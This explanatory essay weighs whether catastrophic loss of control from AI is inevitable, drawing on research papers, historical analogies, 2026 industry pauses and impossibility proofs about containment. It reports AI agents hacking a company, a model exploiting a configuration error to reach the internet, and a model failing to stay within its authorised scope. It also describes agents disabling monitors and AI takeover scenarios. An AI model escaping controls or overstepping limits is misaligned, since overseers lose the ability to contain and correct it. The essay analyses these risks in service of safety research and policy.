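# Is catastrophic loss of control from AI inevitable?

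## What do "loss of control" and "inevitable" mean?

Loss of control means a state in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. The idea predates AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that Alan Turing cited Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* when he raised it. The mathematicians I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener had similar concerns. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, shows that researchers still disagree. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

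Some researchers, company leaders and writers believe that catastrophic loss of control is inevitable once people build AI more capable than themselves. Whether they are right depends largely on what they mean by "control" and "inevitable". The claim is trivially true under some definitions of control, and under some readings of "inevitable" it is a warning that people could still act on.

### The systems in question

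The argument is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, and their successors. Developers train them in two main stages. In pre-training, a neural network (a large web of simple connected units) processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections to reduce the network's mistakes. In post-training, developers refine the model, partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a computer can check as correct. Nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, and developers cannot fully predict how it will behave, according to Bengio and colleagues.

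An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a computer's files, so that it can plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human oversight.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's aims match what its makers or users intend, and misalignment is the lack of it. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned something that looked like the intended aim only while the coin stayed put. Whether it had an "aim" at all is debatable. Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) write in *The Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda from an international conference, that scientists largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's frontier systems have, and that in practice alignment research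 works on behaviour.

### Control of what, and whose?

Most writing on loss of control doesn't define control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, and reliably achieve those goals". Under this definition, wanting to win the lottery doesn't test whether someone has control, because nobody can reliably win it without cheating. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does.

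Chin and colleagues define control by what people can do for themselves, and only indirectly by what they can make a machine do. They give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but still goes hungry because he cannot cook. To be in control, a person or group must be able to set and change goals, and must have a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. They also need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which writers on cybernetics call "requisite variety". Finally, the goals of the parts of their organisation must agree well enough with the goals of the whole. People can lose control when any of these conditions fails, even if nobody else gains it. If AI-generated fake evidence swamps a court, for example, the judges lose some of their control over trials, though no AI system has gained any.

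Control also comes in levels. When an Air Canada chatbot issued discounts against company policy, the company failed to control the chatbot but hardly lost control of the airline. Control is also always held by someone in particular. A government that used AI to watch and steer its citizens might have more control than any government before it, while the citizens had lost most of theirs. So a claim that "humans will lose control" needs to specify which humans and what they will lose control over.

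Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control, in this sense, to AI far below human level, and that the potential for such losses has existed for a long time. If loss of control means this, it is close to inevitable and not very interesting. Chin and colleagues also mention critics who say that people never had control and so cannot lose it. This objection works against an all-or-nothing notion of control, but it is much weaker if control comes in degrees. Nobody runs a national economy as an operator runs a chemical plant, yet some governments plainly steer theirs better than others. The definition's weakness is that the meanings of "plausibly" and "reliably" depend on context, so it doesn't specify when a partial loss becomes the kind that people fear.

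### When control is lost

Governments and safety researchers have tried to define that point. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2025 edition had almost the same wording, but gave artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people, as an example of such systems. The 2026 edition drops the example. The AI doesn't have to be superhuman under either definition.

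Bengio and colleagues define loss of control a little differently, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* bases its emergency response scheme on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible". Responders can still act if recovery is extremely costly, say because it means shutting down a large share of the world's data centres, but if recovery is impossible, the situation lasts indefinitely. Even then the outcome need not be extinction, and the paper gives a range from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

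The 2026 Singapore Consensus covers both scenarios in which people passively cede control and scenarios in which AI systems actively undermine it in pursuit of their own goals. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), passive loss happens when people hand important decisions to AI systems because competitors are doing so or because they trust the systems' judgement. Active loss happens when AI systems get around human oversight or oppose it, whether through unintended behaviour or because somebody designed them to do so. A finance ministry would passively lose control if it adopted the budget its AI system proposed each year, because the proposals were usually good, until no official remembered how to draw one up. An agent that switches off the software monitoring it would be an example of active loss. The extreme case of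 active loss is an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power against human wishes.

Bengio and colleagues limit their chapter on loss of control to the active kind and discuss over-reliance on AI mostly under the topic of human autonomy. Readers comparing estimates of the risk have to check which kind each estimate covers.

According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), the older safety literature treated loss of control as a threshold event, in which a sufficiently capable system either stays under human control or does not. The paper contrasts this with a picture in which people gradually lose control through drift and dependency. It also quotes an AI policy practitioner who finds the term poorly defined. Even a chatbot bypassing one of its own guardrails is technically a loss-of-control event, and that has already happened many times. The question of inevitability concerns only the severe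 cases, in which humanity loses control over matters as large as its survival or the direction of society and cannot readily regain it.

### What people would lose

If AI systems gain great power, it does not immediately follow that people lose theirs. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) assumes that AI rises to power and asks what would happen to people afterwards. Bales distinguishes several forms of disempowerment, which is people's loss of the ability to shape their own future.

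*Domination* is illegitimate power over people. AI systems would dominate people if they ran the army and the banks and used both to make people work for the systems' goals. Power can also be legitimate, as when a basketball coach directs players with their consent and for their benefit.

*Incapacitation* is losing the ability to build a decent life, with food, shelter and friendships. It would happen if AI systems took so much land and energy that people could no longer feed themselves, even if those systems never gave anyone orders.

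*Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. People might be comfortable and free in their daily lives while AI systems decided society's direction.

AI systems could gain the power to achieve things without people losing power. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, may get rich while everybody else gets healthier. Power over others is different, because domination comes at the expense of the dominated. The usual reasons for expecting AI systems to seek power concern the power *to* achieve things. Bales shows that "power" is used in both senses in the argument that power is always held at somebody's expense, AI will gain power, and so people will lose it.

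So the argument needs further steps. AI systems might take resources that people depend on, or they might rule people by force to use their labour and remove them as a threat. A weak system could not dominate humanity, while a very strong one might have little to gain from human labour and little to fear from human resistance. Bales leaves open whether a system of intermediate strength could dominate humanity and benefit from doing so. Even then, trade might serve the system better than force, since force invites retaliation. These doubts about force offer little reassurance about resources, because a system that is indifferent to people could make the world unliveable for them without wanting anything from them.

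### Four claims in one

With these distinctions in hand, the claim that catastrophic loss of control is inevitable comes apart into four:

1. People will build superhuman AI.
2. It will have aims that conflict with human aims.
3. People will be unable to keep control of it, or to regain control once they have lost it.
4. The result will be catastrophic.

Each claim takes the ones before it as given. Let $p_1$ be the probability that people build superhuman AI, $p_2$ the probability that its aims conflict with human ones *if* they build it, and so on down the list. The probability of the whole chain is then

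$$p = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4$$

and this equals 1 only if every factor equals 1. Somebody who gives each claim 90% arrives at about 66% for the chain. That would be a terrifying number, and it is still a long way from inevitable. Pessimists can fairly reply that the factors are not independent. A superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, might be so hard to restrain that $p_3$ is close to 1 once the first two claims hold. The formula allows for this, because each factor is conditional on the earlier ones. It does not allow anyone to skip a factor.

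Bengio and colleagues use a similar breakdown. They write that a loss-of-control scenario requires AI systems to have capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. The deployment environment belongs under the third claim of the four-part version, where it is easy to miss. People decide whether an AI works with critical systems, what it can access and what it has permission to do. A customer-service chatbot has far fewer opportunities to undermine control than an agent with access to cloud computing. Bengio and colleagues add that economic and strategic pressure shapes these decisions, so people will not necessarily choose well.

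Their discussion of propensity also complicates the second claim. A system may undermine control because someone told it to, out of malice or a belief that AI should be free of human control. The system's aims then fully match its user's but conflict with everyone else's.

If one of the four claims turns out to be avoidable, that shows only that catastrophe is not inevitable by this route. People might also cede control step by step, under competitive pressure, to systems that are neither hostile nor superhuman. An outcome can be certain even if no single way of reaching it is, just as a tossed coin must land on one side or the other though neither side is certain. A defender of inevitability could therefore give up the second claim and argue from competition instead. The defender would then have to show that the various routes together make catastrophe unavoidable, which is harder than listing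 them.

### Inevitable in which sense, and by when?

In the strict sense, an outcome is "inevitable" if it is certain to happen whatever anyone now chooses to do. A claim this strong needs a date, because without one its supporters can always say that the catastrophe is still to come, however many years pass without it. Even a small yearly risk, if it never shrinks, also makes a catastrophe almost certain over a long enough period, and this is as true of asteroid strikes as of AI. The date matters in practice too. If loss of control were certain by 2035, there would be little time for research or treaties, while a date of 2500 would leave centuries in which people might change almost everything about how they build and use AI.

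Few published assessments would support a firm date for loss of control. Tegmark and colleagues quote an earlier international review's finding that expert opinion on loss of control "within the next several years" ranged from implausible to likely. Bengio and colleagues call the risk's likelihood, nature and timing "unusually ambiguous". Anyone who accepts that description can still be very worried, but cannot also claim that loss of control is certain by a given year.

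Often "inevitable" means only that catastrophe is likely by default, meaning it will probably happen unless people make an unusual effort or get lucky. Because this is a claim about probability, a single success would not refute it. It also allows that such an effort could work, which gives people a reason to try.

"Inevitable" can also be conditional, meaning that the catastrophe is certain if people continue as now. A doctor can tell a patient that a tumour will kill him if untreated without predicting that he will die of it. Similarly, someone can be quite sure that the present way of building AI ends in disaster and still campaign for a halt, which would make no sense if disaster were certain in the strict sense. "As now" is ambiguous, since it might refer to today's training methods, pace or lack of binding rules, and one of these could change without the others.

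The conditional claim implies the strict one only if we add the premise that people cannot do anything except continue. This premise is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology follows a largely fixed course whatever people choose. The first question it raises is whether anyone can stop superhuman AI from being built.

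## Will superhuman AI be built whatever people decide?

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that nobody can stop AI agents from fully replacing human labour. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and they end the essay by inviting software engineers to work there. They welcome full automation because they expect it to bring medical cures and enormous wealth, and they don't predict an AI takeover. Someone who fears loss of control can still use their argument almost unchanged, because machines that outcompete people at virtually every job would be superhuman in most of the ways that matter for control.

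### The case for a fixed course

Barnett and colleagues begin by noting that each invention depends on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses. They call these dependencies the tech tree and claim that people discover its shape rather than choose it.

Barnett and colleagues base their case partly on the fact that inventors often reach the same result at the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues think AI follows this pattern. They estimate that the computing power needed to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained it about two years later, in 2022.

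They also point to societies that developed apart. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met a civilisation that had evolved separately from his own for over 10,000 years but, like Spain, had irrigated farms, street grids, currency, tax officials and a professional army. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which societies eventually find.

People might still refuse to use what they have discovered, so the argument also depends on bans failing. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments have held back nuclear power, but say this was possible only because coal, gas and hydropower can do the same job. They expect bans to fail when a technology offers a quick, overwhelming advantage and has no substitute. Catholic monarchies censored printers but could not hold back Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth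 century, and smugglers took the designs abroad.

They argue that AI promises this kind of advantage in nearly every field at once, so a country that refused it would quickly fall behind. They also don't think people can settle for AI that merely assists workers. A vacuum cleaner needs a person in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. In their view, the only real choice is whether to hasten the outcome or wait for somebody else to bring it about.

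Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay or regulate such a technology, though not to forgo it. This matters a lot for the risk of losing control, because an extra decade might give researchers enough time to learn how to align these systems.

### Late inventions and missing wheels

Simultaneous invention shows that no single inventor is indispensable. Without Hall, the world would still have got cheap aluminium from Héroult. But nobody was trying to stop either man, so their case is poor evidence of what happens when several governments forbid a line of research.

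The examples are also a biased sample, because inventions that were possible for centuries but occurred to nobody left no patent disputes behind. In Asterisk, the creator of a timeline of more than 1,550 technologies describes one long delay. Hourglasses require blown glass, which craftsmen in the Middle East had about 2,000 years ago, yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338.

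Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, gives a better counterexample in *Technocalvinism*, since it comes from the same society that Barnett and colleagues use. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never on a cart. The Maya built a paved road more than sixty miles long but had no wheeled vehicles. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals, but Drago replies that people can push a wheelbarrow.

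A determinist can answer that carts did reach Mexico eventually. Drago objects that this answer is unfalsifiable, since every gap closes if one waits long enough, and the objection is logically sound. But the way carts arrived supports Barnett and colleagues' argument. The Aztecs could do without carts while none of their neighbours had any, but then a better-armed society conquered the Aztecs. Drago also says that many societies in Africa, Asia and the Americas never formed states because they lacked the kind of competition that produces states. If so, competition explains more than the tech tree does.

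### How competition can fix the outcome

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that military and economic competition can hold societies to a nearly fixed path, even though the people in them make real choices. If ten kingdoms learn of gunpowder and five freely reject it on principle, the other five might conquer them or frighten them into buying cannon. A historian looking back two centuries later would then find gunpowder everywhere and might conclude that nobody ever had a choice. Dafoe also stressed that technology tends to look determined over long periods and whole continents, but much less so to someone studying one laboratory over five years.

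If this is the mechanism, technology develops as if it were determined only while rivals are competing in earnest, the technology strengthens whoever adopts it, and the rivals are unable to agree on limits and verify compliance. People can change the last condition. No international inspector could enter a chemical weapons plant in 1900, but inspectors have done so routinely since 1997.

The requirement that the technology strengthen its adopter is a problem for anyone who believes both that people are bound to build superhuman AI and that it is bound to escape their control, because a weapon that destroys its owner gives the owner no advantage. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, uses this point against the argument from economic necessity. Superintelligence might make the economy grow explosively, but people would probably not survive to benefit. Borretti replies similarly to the claim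 that China will build it if America does not, arguing that if Americans can understand why it would be catastrophic, so can the Chinese.

The more obvious it is that building superhuman AI would be catastrophic, the less incentive anyone has to build it. This only helps if leaders see the danger, and they may not. Each may also believe that their own engineers can control an AI that others could not. The case for inevitability then depends on leaders misjudging the risk, or disagreeing about it, until it is too late. That is quite plausible, given how much experts disagree, but evidence can change leaders' minds.

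### Bombs, clones and codes

Barnett and colleagues name nuclear weapons as the true test of whether humanity can control a technology. In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said he feared that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He qualified his forecast with the words "unless we are successful", and governments then worked to limit the spread of the weapons, notably through the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Today there are nine nuclear powers. Borretti recalls that Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted the bomb. South Africa built several and dismantled them.

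This record is much better than the rule about overwhelming advantages would predict. But some of the countries that went without a bomb relied on an American promise to defend them with nuclear weapons, so they did not give up the whole advantage. The states that already had large arsenals reduced them but did not eliminate them.

Most importantly, nobody prevented the first bomb. If one uncontrolled AI system could do irreversible harm, limiting the builders to nine, as with nuclear weapons, would not be enough. The nuclear record suggests that states can keep latecomers from building a technology for sixty years, but it is much weaker evidence that they could stop the first developer. However, the first bomb was a secret wartime project, so rivals had no chance to negotiate over it.

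Human cloning seems to be a technology that even the leaders held back from developing. Barnett and colleagues call it an apparently genuine counterexample, but they argue that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge, and that it has been feasible for only about one generation. Their first point is fair. A ban is easy to keep when breaking it brings no quick benefit, but AI brings profits quickly.

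Encryption is the hardest case for advocates of restraint. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, prosecuted developers and promoted a chip with a back door for the government. The policy collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. But an encryption program costs nothing to copy, and programmers outside the United States could write their own. Borretti questions how AI, by contrast, can be inevitable when its development is so centralized. He notes that AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars to push the frontier slightly forward, and that the few people who can do it keep moving between the same firms.

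Borretti counts only two companies at the frontier, both in one city, but there are probably more. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are seldom more than six to twelve months behind them (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A finished model is also a file that a thief can copy, which makes it more like encryption software than an unfinished model is. A limit on AI might therefore hold where the encryption rules failed, but only if it applied before training, when a developer still needs a great many chips.

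Drago's favourite precedent is renewable energy, where governments and investors paid for a substitute before it could compete. This partly answers the point about nuclear power. People can restrain a technology more easily when it has a substitute, and they can sometimes create the substitute. For AI, the substitute would be systems that make workers better at their jobs without replacing them. Nobody knows whether such systems could keep up with full automation, and Drago concedes that the market for them may shrink once enough people have lost their income. AI's history suggests that money and choices can at least change how soon the technology arrives. Google chose to publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and donors who expected no return funded OpenAI at the start. Drago thinks such decisions brought general AI decades closer.

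### "Eventually" and "within ten years"

Borretti objects mainly to the use of "inevitable" without a date. It lets people go from "machines will one day be the dominant intelligence" to "so we should build superintelligence now", which is like reasoning that a man who will die someday might as well die today. Borretti proposes adding a number of years, so that something is "10-inevitable" if it is bound to happen within ten years, and denies that superintelligence is 10-inevitable.

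Barnett and colleagues give no date for when superhuman AI will be built, and their argument depends heavily on a long time horizon. They treat a generation of restraint on cloning as little evidence that people can hold back a technology for good. But a delay of a generation would be an enormous gain for somebody trying to avoid a loss of control.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025), who study politics at Georgetown University, call people "strong transformationalists" if they think that AI must transform society, and "weak" ones if they think that it probably will. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge took the strong view in 1983, when he said he was more certain that a technological "singularity" was coming than of how it would happen. Ten years later he added that people would stop at nothing to be first because they had so much to gain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil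 went further and traced a single law of accelerating progress from the Big Bang to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the weak view. He pointed out that the prediction depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, and that neither is guaranteed, even if both are likely.

The evidence that Barnett and colleagues collect supports the weak view much better than the strong one. Parallel inventions and failed bans can make it likely, but not certain, that somebody will build a profitable technology, particularly since some bans have succeeded. In the chain of four claims, then, $p_1$ depends on the deadline. It is higher for later deadlines, and people's decisions affect how fast it rises. After the progress of 2026, it may already be high for deadlines within a decade, but people's decisions can still change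 it.

The belief that superhuman AI is inevitable itself affects whether it gets built. Fisher and Severini argue that this belief creates pressure to build it first. Borretti describes an executive who thinks superintelligence is coming soon regardless and concludes that his company had better build it before anyone else does. If enough executives reason this way, they create the race that each of them assumed would happen anyway.

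Drago also sees Mechanize's hiring as inconsistent with its founders' claim of inevitability, and compares them to Marx, who called the revolution a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet to start it. But people can consistently try to hasten something they believe would happen anyway, and Barnett and colleagues say openly that they want to do this. Hiring people for that purpose does imply that they think recruits affect the timing, in which case people who turn the job down affect it too.

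### The slowdowns of 2026

In 2026 the leading companies began to hold back, at least a little. A public letter had called for preparations to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow work on the most capable models if necessary. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger TheZvi describes the debate that followed over when it would be prudent to slow down, and how alarm grew after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

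OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for successful outputs, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks. The company's largest planned training run and many workloads for its next model, Astra, stayed on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*, and began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September.

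On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for independent evaluators inside each company, for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and for coordination with China. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours that day.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again later that month, after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. This pause lasted 11 days. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October, after repairing weaknesses that its own agents found when told to try to break out. The company also barred internet access. METR and Redwood Research, two groups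 that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in an earlier review and had not verified OpenAI's fixes for them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This may have cost the company more than either pause, since it gave up a product it had expected to launch within weeks.

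Anthropic took its largest step on 30 November, when it delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later ones more capable, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Smaller-scale research continues during the pre-training delay, which Anthropic says it will extend if security is still not good enough in January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

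### Restraint by one company

These companies slowed down while racing their rivals, even though no law required it. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial when rivals are only months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose about half of it by pausing for six weeks.

It is unclear how much Anthropic has actually paused. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new models on 22 September and 9 November. Better evidence of a delay comes from the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. In it, Anthropic had already told investors of a delay of "more than a month". Tech Trenches therefore accepts that the company did postpone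 something.

All of these steps fit the prediction by Barnett and colleagues that people could delay the technology but not abandon it. The training pauses that have ended lasted only weeks, and the companies then resumed building more capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, though neither company has yet had to keep such a promise.

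A company that stops alone may also achieve little. According to a report summarised by Fudan University, it falls behind while its competitors carry on, and the world is hardly safer. The report proposes a joint pause by leading labs in several countries, provided each can verify what the others do. OpenAI's experience supports this. Altman and Brockman write that the September pause had "a real competitive cost" and that they make such decisions without knowing whether other labs keep comparable standards.

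Anthropic's answer is what Amodei calls a Race to the Top, in which one company's good practices attract staff and customers until its rivals copy them. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. TheZvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that rivals then copy the racing as well as the safety practices.

### Restraint by many

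The labs' agreement of 12 September produced no common limit on how fast they develop AI. On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, so a company could comply fully and still develop AI as fast as it liked. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported.

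Companies that want to slow down together also face a legal problem, because competition law may treat an agreement to slow down as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful, according to the Chinese edition of the UA.News article *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. But Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagrees that AI needs to slow down. His company earns its money from the building of AI infrastructure.

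A law would avoid both the cartel problem and the fear of being undercut, at least within one country. Amodei now proposes that Congress require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. According to Common Dreams, a September bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes much further and would ban superintelligence outright and pause advanced development until federal safety rules exist. Neither proposal would bind China. So far, the United States and China have arranged a hotline for AI incidents and further talks.

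So 2026 provides hardly any evidence about restraint by many parties. Rivals said they agreed, which is more than most observers would have expected a year earlier, but they never set an enforceable limit, and nobody can tell whether one would have held.

On 22 November that year, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, called it "lazy" to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is how to build it safely, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He doubted that people could control AI that improved itself without limits, or a system 1,000 times more capable than they are. The next day he added that "this path is not inevitable" and mentioned that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

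Wang's position is less clear than these phrases suggest. He opens the same post by announcing that superintelligence "is arriving", and he thinks the scientific problems of making AI more capable are probably solved. The questions he seems to consider open are how far and how fast AI will develop after that, and whether people will hand society over to it. He asks the industry to leave its "default path", but The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* notes that he does not say whether Meta is on that path.

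Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed the same gap and wrote that Wang never says Meta will slow down or that governments should make it do so. He wants the companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiates a deal with China to make the halt international, an approach no government has tried.

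## Is controlling a more intelligent system impossible in principle?

If people do build superhuman AI, they may still be able to control it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has spent years on that problem, asked in testimony to the US Senate how people can keep power forever over entities that will eventually be more powerful than they are (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023). He told NDTV more recently that finding a positive answer to the question in this form seems extraordinarily hard.

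Part of the difficulty is the wording. If "more powerful" means able to get its way against people, then by definition nobody can keep power over such an entity. Whether greater intelligence must bring that kind of power is an open question. For example, a brilliant prisoner may never get out of his cell. Several researchers have nevertheless argued that nothing can reliably contain a superintelligence, and some claim to have proved this mathematically.

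### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, for any computer program and any input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. Running the program doesn't settle the question, because a program that is still running after a year might finish the next day.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If a perfect tester existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the tester on its own code and does the opposite of the answer. The program would run forever if the answer was "stops", and stop if the answer was "runs forever". The tester would be wrong either way, so a perfect tester cannot exist.

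Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, apply this result to AI. They generously assume that somebody has already written down exactly what counts as harm. They then suppose that a procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people. Take any program T with an input I, and build a new program that does two things:

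1. It runs T on I, sealed off from the world so that this step cannot hurt anyone.
2. When T has finished, it does something harmful.

The new program reaches the second step, and so harms people, if and only if T halts on I. Anyone who could test the new program for harm could therefore find out whether T halts on I, and T could be any program. Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every program, so no procedure can detect harm in every program.

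Alfonseca and colleagues extend this result to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They call a machine containable if some strategy blocks it when it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs the impossible test, so they conclude that containment is impossible.

The proof is valid, but it does not depend on intelligence. The harmful program in the construction is simple and only two lines long, and the theorem applies to ordinary phone software as much as to a superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people open apps routinely. The researchers doubt that this "practical safety" would extend to a superintelligence, but they concede that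 computability theory cannot settle the question.

The paper's definition of containment is also strict, because the strategy has to block every harmful action and allow every harmless one. The theorem doesn't rule out a more cautious checker that blocks whatever it cannot prove harmless. Such a checker would also block many useful actions, and in the extreme case it would block everything.

Alfonseca and colleagues support their case with busy beavers, which are tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. No general method can identify them. When the paper appeared, nobody had managed to analyze about 40 programs with only five internal states, and a superintelligence would be vastly more complicated. But in 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case. People found answers for these particular programs without a general method, although it took them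 decades even for such small ones.

### Programs that engineers design to be checked

Engineers choose which programs to build, so they can build one whose safety they know how to prove. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) make this reply in detail in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They accept that no test works for every possible AI, and add that, by Rice's theorem, the same is true for any non-trivial property of what programs do. But a designer can start with a few components that provably have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

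They also describe a simpler design, in which a second program, the judge, examines each output the model proposes. If the judge rejects the output, the system returns a harmless default answer. This works for any model that is certain to stop. A standard neural network is certain to stop because it performs a fixed amount of calculation on each input. An agent might not stop, because it runs the model in a loop, but limiting the number of steps guarantees that it will.

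Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this sort of reply. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, works for restricted software such as train scheduling, but they think it is useless for a machine that tries to solve problems like poverty or epidemics by taking in the whole state of the world.

They are right that a proof by trying every case would take an enormous amount of computation. An input of 300 bits has $2^{300}$ possible values, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues' judge avoids this by checking only the outputs that the model produces. But somebody has to write the judge. That is easy if it only has to guarantee that a program's estimated probability that a picture shows a cat lies between 0 and 1, but nobody knows how to write a program that recognises whether a business plan will harm anyone. This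 is a very serious obstacle, though the halting problem doesn't cause it, since people would face it even if every program were certain to stop.

In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) answers Melo and colleagues by considering systems that rewrite themselves. He grants that people can, in principle, verify one fixed, finite system at one moment. But he proves that no algorithm can determine, for every self-rewriting system, whether it will still be safe after its next rewrite. He argues that having a second AI supervise the first does not help, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI and would need its own supervisor. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing can stay certified as safe, and that such a system is no longer general.

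The second half of this conclusion depends on his definition of generality, which includes open-ended self-modification. A language model with frozen weights can still translate, write software and discuss law, which most people would call fairly general. The theorem also has the same "for every system" form as the earlier ones. A designer could require a proof of safety before a system adopts a new version of itself. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this option, known as proof-carrying code, and counts it among the methods that sacrifice generality, speed or exactness. So he and Melo and colleagues disagree less about the mathematics than about whether a system with such restrictions would still be worth having. A company may well decide that it isn't if its rivals accept no restrictions.

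### "Not fully" and "not enough"

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, combines results like these with evidence from other fields in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and concludes that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled". He illustrates the problem with a self-driving car whose passenger tells it to stop. Under what he calls explicit control, the car brakes at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it waits until it can pull over safely. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to one. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for orders, and may stop at a gym because it calculates that the passenger would benefit from exercise.

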